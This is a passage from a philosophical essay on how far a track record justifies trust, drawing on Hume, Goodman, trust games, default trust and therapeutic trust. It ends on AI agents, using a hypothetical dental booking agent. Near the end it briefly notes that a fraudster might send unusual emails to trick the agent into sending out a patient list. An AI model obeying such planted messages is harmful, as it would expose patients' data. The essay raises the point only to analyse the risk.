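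One reason is that the lie casts doubt on the rest of the record. Some of the hundred jobs may have counted as successes only because other customers believed Victor when he told them something was already broken. The pianist can't correct for this because she doesn't know how many successes to subtract.

The lie would matter even if Victor had certainly been honest on the other hundred jobs. Suppose nine in ten removal men are honest and would deceive a customer on one job in 10,000, while the tenth is a cheat who would do so on one job in 100. A cheat would complete a hundred jobs without deceiving anyone about 37 per cent of the time, and an honest man about 99 per cent of the time. Victor's hundred honest jobs multiply the odds that he is honest by only 2.7, which raises the probability from 90 to 96 per cent. But a cheat is a hundred times as likely as an honest man to deceive a customer,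 so the lie divides the odds by 100. The probability that Victor is honest falls to about 20 per cent, and he would need roughly 460 more honest jobs to bring it back to 96 per cent.

These figures are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever cheats behave honestly most of the time and honest people hardly ever cheat. It doesn't apply to every lie. If Victor tells a customer that her ugly sofa is lovely, the pianist learns almost nothing about whether he would lie about a vase, because honest removal men say such things all the time.

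## Why past behaviour predicts some things better than others

Every estimate of how Victor's next job would go assumed that it would resemble his earlier ones. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what could justify such an assumption. Logic can't, because there is no contradiction in supposing that bread, which has always nourished people, will poison them tomorrow. Experience can't either, because even if the future has always resembled the past, concluding that it will continue to do so assumes the thing in question. Hume thought people draw such conclusions out of habit, and he expected them to keep doing so.

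Someone who sets Hume's doubts aside still has to decide in which respects the future will resemble the past. Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. If the date is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An emerald first examined in January will be green if emeralds go on being green, but blue if they go on being grue.

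Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". He suggested that we prefer the words people have long used to make predictions.

A record of past behaviour supports a prediction only with an assumption about which of its patterns will continue, and we have much better grounds for that assumption in some cases than in others. Suppose an employee is on probation until 1 June and has worked hard for five months. Her record fits "she works hard" and "she works hard until 1 June" equally well, and some employees do stop working hard when probation ends. Her manager can't tell which description is right by studying the five months more closely, and needs some idea of why she works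 hard.

### What physical laws contribute

Suppose a village bridge has carried cars weighing up to 2 tonnes for thirty years, and a 20-tonne fire engine now needs to cross it. A villager who knows only the bridge's history has a record of perhaps a hundred thousand successful crossings. She could use the rule of succession to calculate very high odds that the next car will cross safely. But the rule doesn't account for weight, so she can't use it to predict whether the fire engine will too.

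An engineer can calculate what will happen. If the bridge rests on steel beams with a support at each end, and a weight W stands in the middle, the greatest stress in the steel is

WL/(4S)

Here L is the span, and S is a quantity that depends on the size and shape of the beams. Suppose the span is 10 metres and S is 0.004 cubic metres for all the beams together. Ignoring the bridge's own weight, a 2-tonne car causes a stress of about 12 megapascals, the fire engine about 123, and a 45-tonne lorry about 276. Ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently at about 250. The bridge should therefore hold the fire engine but not the lorry, although it has never carried anything close to the weight of either.

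The engineer's formula also rests on past observations, so it doesn't answer Hume. But those observations include tests on beams of many sizes, some deliberately loaded until they failed, as well as crossings of a single bridge. The formula also shows which features of the crossings matter. Every vehicle so far may have weighed less than 2 tonnes and had a local driver, but the engineer knows that only the weight affects whether the bridge will hold the fire engine.

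She can also foresee failures that are not evident from the record. If road salt corrodes the beams, S falls and the same car causes more stress than it used to. Repeated loading can also make cracks grow, so each crossing that the villager counts as another success may leave the bridge slightly weaker.

Even so, engineers can apply the laws badly. In 1907 the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction and killed dozens of workers. According to Nickel's *Trust in engineering*, its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended cantilever construction beyond its earlier scope without enough testing. He was also out of touch with the people on site, who could see increasing signs of strain.

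Nickel suggests that saying a driver trusts a bridge to hold her car arguably explains nothing more than saying she relies on it, because she doesn't think the bridge ought to take her dependence into account. He calls this purely practical attitude "strategic reliance". But few drivers could do the engineer's calculation, so they depend indirectly on unknown engineers, who are responsible for the bridge and whom drivers can properly trust or blame. O'Driscoll, Lee and Fu (2019), in *Physics Enhanced Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people generally trust systems designed on physical principles, even though physics has unanswered questions. Most people's confidence in such systems must rest largely on confidence in other people.

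### Character and habit

Hume thought that human behaviour could be as predictable as a building. He said that if an honest and wealthy friend visited his house, he would no more expect the friend to stab him for his silver inkstand than expect the house, which was new and solid, to fall down. This is surely right about some people and some actions, since most of us are more confident that our friends won't murder us than that our cars will start.

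The difference shows when circumstances change. An engineer can use a formula to calculate how a bridge that has carried 2 tonnes will respond to 20, but there is no such formula for how someone who has resisted a temptation of £20 will respond to one of £20,000. People and computers running trained models also obey physical laws, but nobody can use mechanics to calculate whether a club treasurer will steal.

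Knowing someone's character and habits partly makes up for this. A man who has locked his shop at six every evening for years will probably lock it at six tomorrow, but the habit may not survive a change in opening hours. Character carries over to new situations better than habit does. If a woman returns extra change because she thinks keeping it is wrong, she will probably return a lost wallet as well. But her friends can only guess how tired, frightened or badly in debt she would have to be to act differently.

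According to *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, trust between people concerns the uncertainty created by the other person's agency, whereas trust in systems concerns performance and reliability. This distinction matters most when the other person knows that someone is keeping a record.

### When good behaviour is a means

Past behaviour can be a less reliable guide to people than to objects such as bridges, because a person can behave well for years to get an opportunity to behave badly.

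Suppose a cricket club's treasurer has correctly paid a hundred bills, none of them over £50. The club has just sold a field for £80,000, and having the treasurer look after the money until it is needed would save £2,000 in professional fees. Suppose also that 90 per cent of treasurers are honest whatever the sum. The other 10 per cent are opportunists who behave perfectly while the stakes are low but would steal £80,000 if they had the chance.

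Before the treasurer paid any bills, the odds that he was honest were nine to one. To update them, the club should multiply by the probability that an honest treasurer would produce this record and divide by the probability that an opportunist would. Both probabilities are 1, so the odds are

9 × 1/1 = 9

The probability that the treasurer is honest is still 90 per cent, and it would be the same if he had paid ten thousand bills. His record fits "he is honest" and "he is honest with small sums" equally well, just as the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". Victor's hundred honest jobs did slightly raise the probability that he was honest, but only because the cheats in that example sometimes cheated on ordinary jobs.

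The rule of succession gives odds of 101 to one that the next payment will be correct. If the club applied those odds to the £80,000, it would let him hold the money, because the possible loss is only forty times the possible gain. But the correct odds are nine to one, and at those odds the club would lose £6,200 on average.

A few larger payments would be much better evidence. Suppose an opportunist would steal £5,000 half the times he handled it. Each time the treasurer handles that amount honestly, the odds that he is trustworthy double, so after three times they are 72 to one, which is high enough to trust him with the £80,000. But this works only if he doesn't know about the field. An opportunist who expects £80,000 next month has a good reason to leave £5,000 alone, so his honesty with it is no better evidence than his honesty with the small bills.

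### The last round

*The Problem of Trust* (Faulkner 2017) uses a version of the trust game in which an investor can hand £100 to a trustee. The money quadruples, and the trustee can share the £400 or keep it all. A selfish trustee has no reason to share if they play only once, but he has one if they expect to keep playing, because an investor he cheats won't come back.

However, this reason disappears if both know which round is the last. A selfish trustee will keep everything in the last round, so the investor won't invest in it. The trustee then has nothing to gain by sharing in the round before, so the investor won't invest in that one either. Faulkner notes that the same reasoning applies back to the first round, which removes the case for cooperating in any of them.

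People seem to build reputations even in dealings they know will end, but some formal models of such dealings had left no room for reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, examined why. They took a model of a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors and added a little uncertainty about what the players stand to gain. With this change, the store can benefit from building a reputation.

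Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. A firm that expects several competitors may rationally fight the early ones at a loss, because a reputation for fighting will discourage the others. A record of ruthlessness can therefore be as calculated as a record of kindness. A firm that has ruined three newcomers might well tolerate the last one, since there are no others left to discourage.

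The same idea applies to the trust game. Suppose a trustee meets ten investors one after another, and each investor knows how he treated the earlier ones. If he shares, he returns £200 and the investor gains £100, but if he keeps the money, she loses £100. One trustee in ten is honest and always shares. The rest are selfish and care only about how much money they end up with.

The tenth investor needs at least a 50 per cent chance that the trustee is honest, since a selfish one would certainly cheat her. The ninth needs only a 25 per cent chance, because a selfish trustee will sometimes share with her to attract the tenth. The requirement halves again for each earlier investor, so 10 per cent is more than enough for the first seven.

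| Investor | Chance that a selfish trustee shares with her | Chance that he is honest if he has shared every time, including with her |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 6th | 100% | 10% |
| 7th | 78% | 12.5% |
| 8th | 43% | 25% |
| 9th | 33% | 50% |
| 10th | 0% | 100% |

A selfish trustee always shares with the first six investors. The eighth investor will invest only if the chance that the trustee is honest is at least 12.5 per cent. If selfish trustees always shared with the seventh investor too, sharing with her would not be evidence of honesty, and the chance would stay at 10 per cent. Selfish trustees therefore have to cheat her some of the time, so that sharing with her raises the chance that a trustee is honest. From the eighth investor onwards, each invests only half the time, and once one declines to invest, the rest do too.

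Good behaviour towards the seventh, eighth and ninth investors is better evidence than good behaviour towards the first six, because a selfish trustee is less likely to behave well that late. Similarly, a landlord might learn more from a tenant's last month than from the previous three years, because a tenant who is about to leave has less to lose by not paying. This evidence is mainly useful to the tenant's next landlord, since the current one gets it too late to make much use of it.

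If nine trustees in ten were honest instead of one in ten, everyone would invest, and a selfish trustee would share with the first nine investors and cheat the tenth. Before he cheated, nobody could tell from his behaviour that he was selfish.

### Trusting a stranger once

Faulkner describes a "problem of trust" that arises when three things are true. Someone needs to rely on another person who might let her down. She knows they will deal with each other only once, or a fixed number of times. She knows nothing about his particular motives, but knows that people in his position generally have something to gain by being unreliable. It then seems irrational for her to rely on him. Yet in experiments where strangers play the trust game only once, most cooperate.

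A contract, or the prospect of more business, would remove the problem by changing the situation. The philosopher David Gauthier thinks this misses the point, and tries to show that cooperation can be rational simply because both sides benefit. He argues that people do better if they are disposed to cooperate fairly with others who are similarly disposed, because known opportunists get fewer chances to cooperate.

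Faulkner objects that opportunists will learn to appear cooperative. He compares them to viceroy butterflies, which on the traditional account are good to eat but escape blue jays by looking like monarchs, which are not. If there were too many viceroys, jays would stop avoiding butterflies that look like monarchs, and the disguise would be useless. Something similar limits the number of people who can profit by pretending to be honest, but the limit depends on the society. So an investor who assumes that most trustees are honest needs evidence about the people around her, and if she has it, she is less ignorant of their motives than the problem requires.

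Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, also conclude from an evolutionary model that good conduct will survive only if people can detect trustworthiness. They see a role for organisations that track how people behave online, possibly for a fee. Such records would help expose people who have already cheated, but not those still waiting for a large enough opportunity.

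Philip Pettit's solution is that almost everyone wants other people's good opinion. By handing over her £100, the investor shows that she thinks well of the trustee, and he may share the money to deserve that opinion. Faulkner accepts that this is sometimes a reason to rely on people. But a stranger may want £400 more than he wants her good opinion, and she can't tell whether he does if she knows nothing about his motives.

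Faulkner's own solution develops Bernard Williams's idea that a society needs its members to value trustworthiness for its own sake and not just for its benefits. An investor who valued trust in this way would see a reason to hand over the money whatever she thought the trustee would do, although other considerations might outweigh it. This may well explain why people invest in the experiments. It helps less if an investor wants to know whether she will get anything back, since that depends on how many trustees share her values. Faulkner's objection to Gauthier therefore seems to apply to this solution too.

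### Whether trust needs freedom

If the trustee had no choice but to share, the investor would have no problem. Dunn (2000), in *Trust and Political Agency*, calls trust a "policy for handling the freedom of other human agents". McLeod similarly argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we would not need to trust people if we had some guarantee that they would come through for us. One might conclude that we need trust only when people are somewhat unpredictable.

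A person's behaviour can be perfectly regular even when nothing guarantees it. Suppose two clerks, Ruth and Dennis, work at different branches of a bank, and neither has ever taken money from the safe at night. Dennis can't, because his safe has a time lock. Ruth knows the combination to hers and could open it at any time. The bank doesn't need to trust Dennis with the money overnight, but it does trust Ruth, even if her manager is as sure of her as he is of the time lock.

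On Hume's view, Ruth's honesty can be as dependable as a lock while she remains free to steal. He thought that people are free when they can act as they choose, and that someone with a settled character will choose predictably. If a settled character instead made people less free, and trust required freedom, then oddly we would have to trust our friends less as we became surer of their honesty.

The claim that trust is for cases of uncertainty is still partly right. Dunn thinks that trust, considered as a way of acting, is essentially about coping with uncertainty over time, and Ruth's manager faces very little uncertainty. But Faulkner says only that trust is *unproblematic* when we know that the other person is trustworthy, which seems a better description. Certainty about Ruth makes trusting her easy, whereas trusting Dennis is unnecessary because the safety of the money doesn't depend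 on what he chooses to do.

How much we can learn from a record also depends on how free the person was to behave badly. If the cricket club required a second signature on every payment, the treasurer's record would be weak evidence of honesty. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* reports that, according to a growing body of research, enforcing cooperation can also weaken people's own motivation to cooperate. A second signature may still be sensible for £80,000. But to learn how the treasurer behaves when nobody can stop him, the club would have to give him sole control of some money, preferably enough to tempt a thief but no more than it could afford to lose.

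## Reasons to trust that do not come from a track record

A driver who goes through a green light trusts the drivers on the other road to stop at their red one, even though she knows nothing about how they drive. If trust could be justified only by the trustee's past behaviour, she would have to slow down at every green light until she could see that the other cars had stopped. Philosophers have proposed several other grounds for trust, but some of these also depend on a record, often someone else's.

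### Trusting by default

In *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) use the red light to introduce a dispute about whether trust needs reasons. Reductivists think people are entitled to trust only when they have positive reasons to, while anti-reductivists think people are often entitled to trust by default, as long as nothing counts against it. At first, reductivists seem to condemn the driver, along with small children who trust their parents before they can understand what a reason for trusting is. Anti-reductivists seem to let parents leave their children at a stranger's house without asking any questions.

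Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that people are by default entitled to trust someone to do what an operative norm requires of them, unless there is reason to doubt that they will. Traffic law requires drivers to stop at red lights, so other road users may trust them to stop. The default doesn't cover a stranger lending someone £50, because no norm requires it.

On this view, norms justify trust because people mostly follow them, even when they would gain by breaking them. People form habits of compliance, and others glare or honk at those who don't comply. People also enforce norms at a cost to themselves, as the ultimatum game shows. One player proposes how to divide $100, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, but proposers tend to offer around $40, and responders tend to reject very unequal offers. Simion and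 Willard-Kyle interpret these rejections as people paying to enforce a norm of fairness.

They also report an experiment with much larger sums, in which only one of 24 responders rejected an offer at the highest stakes. They reply that people can override defaults. That is fair, but if people stop enforcing norms when enforcement becomes expensive, the norms may protect trusters least when there is most to lose.

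The truster also loses the entitlement if he knows, or should have known, that people often break the norm. Someone who has lived in Glasgow for six years should know that pedestrians there cross wherever they like, so he isn't entitled to trust them to use the crossings.

Leaving a child at a stranger's house is a harder case for Simion and Willard-Kyle, because there is surely a norm against neglecting a child in one's care. They can answer that being entitled to believe something doesn't entitle one to act on it. If 999 strangers in 1,000 would look after the child properly, the parents could be entitled to believe that this one would. But Coleman's condition compares the odds with the possible loss, and odds of 999 to one are good enough for lending a stranger an umbrella but not for leaving a child with him.

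A reductivist could say that this supports her view, since the fact that people generally follow norms is a reason to trust them. Simion and Willard-Kyle reply that a reason to trust can exist without the truster having it. The driver's trust is reasonable because trust of this kind is reliable enough, and she doesn't need a theory of why people obey traffic lights.

This seems right, but the entitlement then depends on how people in general behave, whether or not she knows anything about it. Simion and Willard-Kyle define norms broadly, so that a norm need not be part of any social practice. Suppose morality requires people to give a tenth of their income to the poor, and hardly anyone does. A newcomer who trusted each stranger to have done it would nearly always be wrong. If Simion and Willard-Kyle reply that such a norm is not operative, then people are entitled to trust because others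 generally follow the norm. The driver needs no record of the particular person approaching the junction, but her entitlement still depends on how drivers generally behave.

The right default may therefore vary from place to place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tony Coady thinks we should trust what people tell us by default in any social climate, whereas Karen Jones thinks the right default depends on the climate and on what we are trusting people about. Researchers measure people's defaults by asking in surveys whether most people can be trusted, without specifying which people or what is at stake. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, reports that people who give the trusting answer tend to be healthier and better at detecting lies. They also do better economically, although the study that found this also found that too much trust lowers income. Trusting people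 are evidently not all gullible, but perhaps many of them trust strangers because they live among honest people, which would be good for their incomes anyway.

### Credentials and roles

Suppose a surgeon in her first week at work is about to operate on a patient who knows nothing about her except her job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers count a trustee's social role among the facts that can justify trust. A role can do this partly because it comes with norms, as driving comes with traffic laws. But norms don't make anyone good at surgery, so the patient also needs some reason to think that surgeons are competent.

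A credential can be a reason to trust someone who has no track record. Suppose a nursing school has trained 2,000 nurses, of whom 20 later proved dangerous. An employer who knows only this can be about 99 per cent confident that a new graduate who has never worked a shift will not prove dangerous. The employer is still relying on a record, but it is the record of nurses who trained there earlier. It provides a starting estimate, as the pianist's general knowledge of removal men did for Victor, and the nurse's own record will gradually matter more.

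This explains some of the ways credentials mislead people. If the school halves the length of its training, its reputation may stay high for years, because the nurses who earned it trained under the old system. Zholia Alemi's patients relied on the record of qualified doctors, but she had never qualified, so that record was no evidence about her.

A new nursing school has no earlier graduates, but its credentials could still give an employer some reason to trust a new nurse. If students must insert twenty drips under supervision to pass, each graduate already has a short record of her own. She also has something to lose before she starts her first job, because the regulator can strike nurses off the register. This incentive is closer to a reason for trust that doesn't depend on a record, though an employer still needs some evidence that the regulator uses its power.

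### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

Sometimes people trust in spite of a bad record. Suppose Kate is sixteen, and the last time her parents went away she held a party and somebody broke a window. Her parents leave her in charge of the house again, thinking she may well let them down but hoping the responsibility will be good for her. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Simpson describes a similar case from Holton, in which a shopkeeper puts a man convicted of petty theft on the till. If everyone judged the man by his past, he would never get back into ordinary society.

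These decisions can be sensible. Suppose Kate's parents would save £100 on a house-sitter, a wild party would cost them £1,000, and they think there is a 70 per cent chance that she will behave. They would need a chance of about 91 per cent to break even, so on average they would lose £230. But suppose that leaving her in charge also raises the chance that she will grow up responsible by ten percentage points, and that they would pay £5,000 to be certain that she will. The increase is worth £500 to them, so leaving her in charge gains them £270 on average.

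But the £500 is no evidence that she will behave, and the chance of a party is still 30 per cent. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) grants that trust can be useful in many ways, for instance by building the self-esteem of the person trusted. But she argues that our reasons for trusting a particular person to do a particular thing concern whether that person is trustworthy in the matter, not whether trust would be useful. Hieronymi adds that the more a truster has to rely on other reasons, the less she trusts.

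If Kate overheard her father say, "I doubt she'll manage it, but it will do her good," she could fairly complain that her parents didn't really trust her. She could make much the same complaint if they came home and were visibly amazed to find the house intact.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different account by Karen Frost-Arnold, on which trust can be a kind of acceptance. Kate's parents can accept that she will look after the house, and plan accordingly, without believing that she will. This explains how they can sensibly book a hotel. But Hieronymi could agree and still say that they are relying on Kate without yet fully trusting her, because acting on a supposition is close to what Holton called reliance.

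Philip Pettit and Victoria McGeer both suggest that trusting people can make them more likely to deserve it. On Pettit's account, trustees who want other people's good opinion may do what they are trusted to do, such as share an investor's money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this mechanism can be too "cunning" for the truster to notice. If trust requires more than self-interest in the trustee, a truster who deliberately exploited a trustee's desire for esteem would not really be trusting that person.

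The mechanism also works badly in the cases where people want to use trust as therapy. It depends on Kate thinking that her parents have a good opinion of her, and she won't think that if she knows they expect a party.

McGeer's account avoids this difficulty by starting from hope. Parents can openly hope for behaviour they don't expect, and she thinks their hope can have a "galvanizing effect" on how their daughter sees herself. On this view, Kate needn't complain of half-hearted trust, because she could find her parents' hope inspiring. McGeer even thinks trust is more substantial when the available evidence doesn't support it. She argues that such trust can still be rational, because people who respond to this kind of hope are likely to prove trustworthy.

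This argument does not seem to give Kate's parents a reason to trust her beyond the evidence and the benefits. If she is likely to respond to their trust, they have evidence that she will behave if they trust her, and their trust does not go beyond that evidence. If she isn't likely to respond, they are again trusting her for the sake of the benefits. Hope is not enough for trust either. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts. The lender may be full of hope that she will be repaid, even though she stopped trusting the borrower years ago.

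McGeer is right that parents should ask how Kate will behave if they trust her, which may be better than her past behaviour suggests. But they can answer only from what they know of Kate, of other teenagers and of themselves at sixteen. Since the parents in McGeer's example hope for improvement "in the fullness of time", the therapy could succeed even if Kate holds another party this weekend.

### Depending on someone as a reason

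Paul Faulkner describes affective trust, in which the truster expects her dependence to motivate the trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "bootstrapping attitude" because choosing to trust someone in this way is supposed to create the reasons that justify trusting them.

Suppose a tourist asks a man in the street which platform the last train leaves from. On Faulkner's account, she presumes that he will see that she depends on him and expects the truth, and that, other things being equal, he will tell her the truth for that reason. In trusting him, she takes him to be trustworthy, which makes it reasonable for her to believe his answer. Faulkner adds that her trust makes a true answer more likely, because people have absorbed social norms of trustworthiness and value living up to them.

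He offers this as the solution to a problem about communication, that hearers want the truth but speakers want to be believed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. Peter Graham replies that if speakers have absorbed norms of honesty, they never wanted only to be believed, so the problem disappears. Mona Simion points out that someone can want both to be believed and to tell the truth. If either is right, the tourist may not need Faulkner's solution and could trust the man by default.

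Moreover, the man may not act on the reason to help that the tourist's dependence gives him. A local who enjoys sending tourists to the wrong platform has the same reason as a helpful one. Sanford Goldberg makes a similar point about a teenager who promises to be home by midnight. If she is late, her parents are entitled to hold her responsible, even if they were never entitled to believe that she would act responsibly. Goldberg is objecting to theories on which a speaker's assurance gives hearers a reason to presume that she is trustworthy, but his point seems to apply to Faulkner's view too.

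*The Epistemology of Testimonal Trust* defends assurance by distinguishing the reasons it provides, which make a belief reasonable, from a speaker's reliability, which makes the belief likely to be true. We can have either without the other. So the tourist can reasonably believe a polite answer in a town full of practical jokers if she has never heard about them. But to catch her train she needs people who are reliable, and depending on them makes them reliable only if they care that she depends on them.

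### Standing by a friend

Friends seem to owe each other trust that doesn't change with every piece of evidence. According to Judith Baker, trusting a friend can require us to ignore evidence of guilt, whereas believing something never requires us to ignore evidence against it. Simpson retells McGeer's example from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, in which Lydgate, a young doctor, is plausibly rumoured to have taken a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends decide to wait for evidence that will clear him, but she insists on believing in his innocence at once, since withholding judgement would mean giving up the friendship.

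Some loyalty of this kind is just good use of a long record. Suppose an old friend of an accountant puts the odds that the accountant is honest at 999 to one, and a new client puts them at nine to one. Money then goes missing, which is ten times as likely if the accountant is dishonest. The friend's odds fall to about 100 to one, and the client's to slightly worse than even. Both have given the evidence the same weight, though the friend may look as if she is ignoring it.

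Two more discoveries as damaging as the first, and independent of it, would lower even the friend's odds to about 50-50. If she still had no doubts, the record could not justify her confidence, but Jones's view of trust as an emotion may explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares trust with anger, which makes people notice whatever justifies it and overlook the rest. The same selective attention makes trust stable, whether or not the trusted person is honest.

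Baker also distinguishes two ways trust can be rational, one directed at truth and the other at some further goal. A woman might trust her brother because trusting him is part of loving him, not because she has weighed the evidence. This is more plausible if trust is an emotion or a way of acting than if it is a belief, since their relationship isn't a sensible reason to believe he is innocent. She could still visit him, listen to his side and help with his defence while admitting to herself that she doesn't know whether he did it. Friendship may require no more than that, although Dorothea would evidently disagree.

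### Following the evidence

Simpson accepts that people may reasonably trust beyond the evidence, as Bishop Myriel did, but he argues that this is not the normal case, because the practical benefits of trust depend on trusting the trustworthy. Normally, he claims, the practice of trusting serves to ensure that we trust trustworthy people, partly by encouraging people to become trustworthy. He infers that accepting an invitation to trust is a rational default as long as the practice continues. How often the default survives without revision, he adds, depends on how firmly norms of trustworthiness are established in a culture. He therefore agrees with Simion and Willard-Kyle that trust can be a sensible starting point, and explains this by the same general tendency to keep to norms.

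As Pozzi (2024) explains in *On the normality of trust*, Simpson holds that trust should follow the evidence whenever the truster has an "overriding concern for outcomes". Kate's parents could leave her in charge of the house as therapy, but it would be outrageous to leave her in charge of a baby for the same reason. The main exception is repairing trust after a betrayal. If a woman took her husband back only once she had good evidence of his fidelity, she might wait for ever, because he can't show that he is faithful to her until she gives him another chance.

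Many philosophers think that gathering evidence about someone is incompatible with trusting them. A woman who secretly follows her husband's car to check that he drives straight home does not trust him to do so. Simpson replies that following the evidence means using what one already has, whereas searching for more may undermine trust.

He also denies that trust based on evidence is cold, and Pozzi finds this part of his argument convincing. Someone who trusts on the evidence shows that she believes the other person is competent and willing to keep a commitment, which is a way of respecting them. Kate would presumably prefer her parents to leave her the house because they thought she would look after it. This fits Hieronymi's point that people can object to being trusted for the good it will do them.

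Pozzi objects that Simpson neglects people to whom commitments are not normally kept, because of structural inequality. Simpson can reply that whether to trust by default depends on how well established the norms are, but it may be a mistake to judge this for a society as a whole. If local landlords keep their word to most tenants but routinely break it to immigrants, trusting a landlord by default will work well for most tenants but could get an immigrant evicted.

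Even if Simpson is right that good trust requires evidence, that evidence need not come from the trustee's own past. It can be a norm, a credential or a reason to think that the trustee will respond well to trust. These usually depend on past events, but the events may have involved other people.

### Whether trusters must know their reasons

Suppose a grandmother meets babysitters for five minutes each and judges correctly whether she can trust nine in ten of them, but can't explain how she does it. Whether her trust is justified depends on whether justification requires reasons available to the truster.

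Internalists think that people who trust rationally must have access to their reasons. Hardin's account, in which people make estimates and update them, is one example. Internalism fits the common-sense view that parents should be able to say why they are leaving their child with someone. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reasons for trust can be too numerous and subtle to consider consciously. A grandmother, for example, may be responding to a babysitter's posture or to how long he takes to answer.

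Externalists think trust is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the truster knows the process is reliable. On this view, the driver at the green light can be justified without having thought about norms.

Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, treats trusting well as a skill, like archery or driving. A skilled truster is someone whose trust would succeed reliably enough in suitable conditions. Just as we don't judge drivers by how they perform when drunk or on sheet ice, we shouldn't judge trusters by how they perform under manipulation or when a trustee would gain enormously from betraying them. This is a reasonable way to define the skill, though it excludes the confidence tricks and huge temptations that people most need protection from.

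Carter also describes trust that succeeds by luck. An inspector hunting an art thief asks a museum curator for help, knowing that the curator has always been trustworthy. But the thief is the curator's lover, and the curator tosses a coin to decide whether to betray the inspector. The coin lands in the inspector's favour. The inspector relied competently on an excellent record, but his trust succeeded because of the coin toss.

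A common objection to externalism is that it doesn't require people to examine their reasons, even though prejudice can affect whom they trust. An externalist can answer that prejudice is an unreliable process, so distrust based on it is unjustified. That is true, but a prejudiced person is unlikely to discover the problem without some reflection.

To decide whether to hire a babysitter on her mother's word, the grandmother's daughter needs to know whether her mother's way of judging babysitters is reliable. If it is, the trust is justified. The obvious way to find out is to look at how the babysitters her mother liked turned out. So even when the babysitter has no track record, the grandmother needs one as a judge of babysitters.

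## What an AI system's past behaviour shows about its future behaviour

A grandmother who has judged babysitters well for years will probably judge the next one well too, because people's skills change slowly and carry over to similar cases. Both assumptions are less safe for an AI system.

A hypothetical dental practice uses an artificial agent to answer patients' emails and book their appointments. In 174 days the agent has dealt with 1,740 emails without making a serious mistake. It is built around a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's developer trained it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it mostly produced the kind of text the developer wanted. The practice manager would like to know what she can infer from the 1,740 emails about how the agent will handle the next one.

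### What kind of regularity is missing

AI systems follow physical laws, as bridges do, so a lack of such laws can't be what makes them hard to predict. A system's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, and anyone with the same weights, software, input and random numbers could reproduce its reply, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

The engineer could calculate whether the village bridge would hold a fire engine, but nobody has a formula that predicts the agent's reply from a few features of an email. In general, the only way to find out what the model will do is to run it. Language models are deep neural networks, and Durán and Pozzi make the related point that nobody can stop such a network partway through, account for everything in it, and work out what it will compute next.

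An engineer who knows that a bridge can hold 20 tonnes also knows that it can hold 15. We know of no similar scale of difficulty for the emails an AI agent handles, so success with a hard one doesn't guarantee success with an easier one. An agent that can schedule appointments for a family of five around school hours might still book someone in for a date that doesn't exist, such as 30 February.

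The record is still useful, because an agent that has handled 1,740 emails well will probably handle another ordinary one well. But this prediction depends on the next email resembling the earlier ones, and with language models it is hard to judge which similarities matter.

Sampling is the smallest difficulty. At each step the model assigns a probability to every next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two identical emails can get different replies. Suppose the agent quotes the wrong price for a filling in one reply out of 200. The manager will probably get the right answer if she asks once, and learn very little, but she has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake if she asks 200 times. Laplace's rule suits this case well, because the chance of a mistake is the same each time. She could also turn the sampling off, but the agent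 might then give the wrong price every time.

Sampling is more of a problem for engineers who are used to showing that a component either meets its specification or doesn't. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and telecommunications. They note a growing recognition that this yes-or-no approach doesn't work for systems with sampled outputs. One interviewee, who designs driver-assistance systems, aims for a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. By the rule for records with no failures, demonstrating that rate would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or 34,000 years for one car driven continuously. A million cars each driven for an hour a day could do it in 300 days, provided the software stayed the same throughout.

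A language model that has handled a request well may not do so when the request is worded differently. A receptionist sees that "Can I move my check-up?" and "any chance of shiftin my chekup" are the same request. A language model receives them as different sequences of tokens, which it will usually, but not necessarily, treat alike. Researchers can make image classifiers change their answers completely by altering a picture in ways that nobody can see, so inputs that look alike to us may not be alike for a trained model. There is a similar problem with inferring one ability from another. A person who passes a law exam probably understands a good deal of law that wasn't in the exam, because those abilities tend to go together in people. We have less reason to assume that they go together in a model.

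The agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and data its model works with. OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* lists web search, file analysis and memory among the tools available to one of its models, all of which can change the model's input. If the practice's calendar supplier starts writing the month before the day, the agent may begin booking patients for 5 March instead of 3 May, even though the model's weights haven't changed. An agent with six months of stored notes also works from different inputs than it did in its first week.

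Tools also let an agent carry out long tasks, in which mistakes accumulate. If rearranging a day's appointments takes twenty steps, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of going right, the whole task goes right only 82 per cent of the time. An early mistake can also leave the agent in a situation that nobody has tested.

The most serious gap in the agent's record concerns emails of a kind it has never received. Perhaps nobody has yet tried to trick it into sending out the patient list. A fraudster will try unusual messages until one works, so the agent's success with typical emails is little evidence of how it would respond to him. The cricket club had a similar problem with its treasurer, but the agent's record would have this gap even if the agent had no motives.

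### Whose record it is after an update

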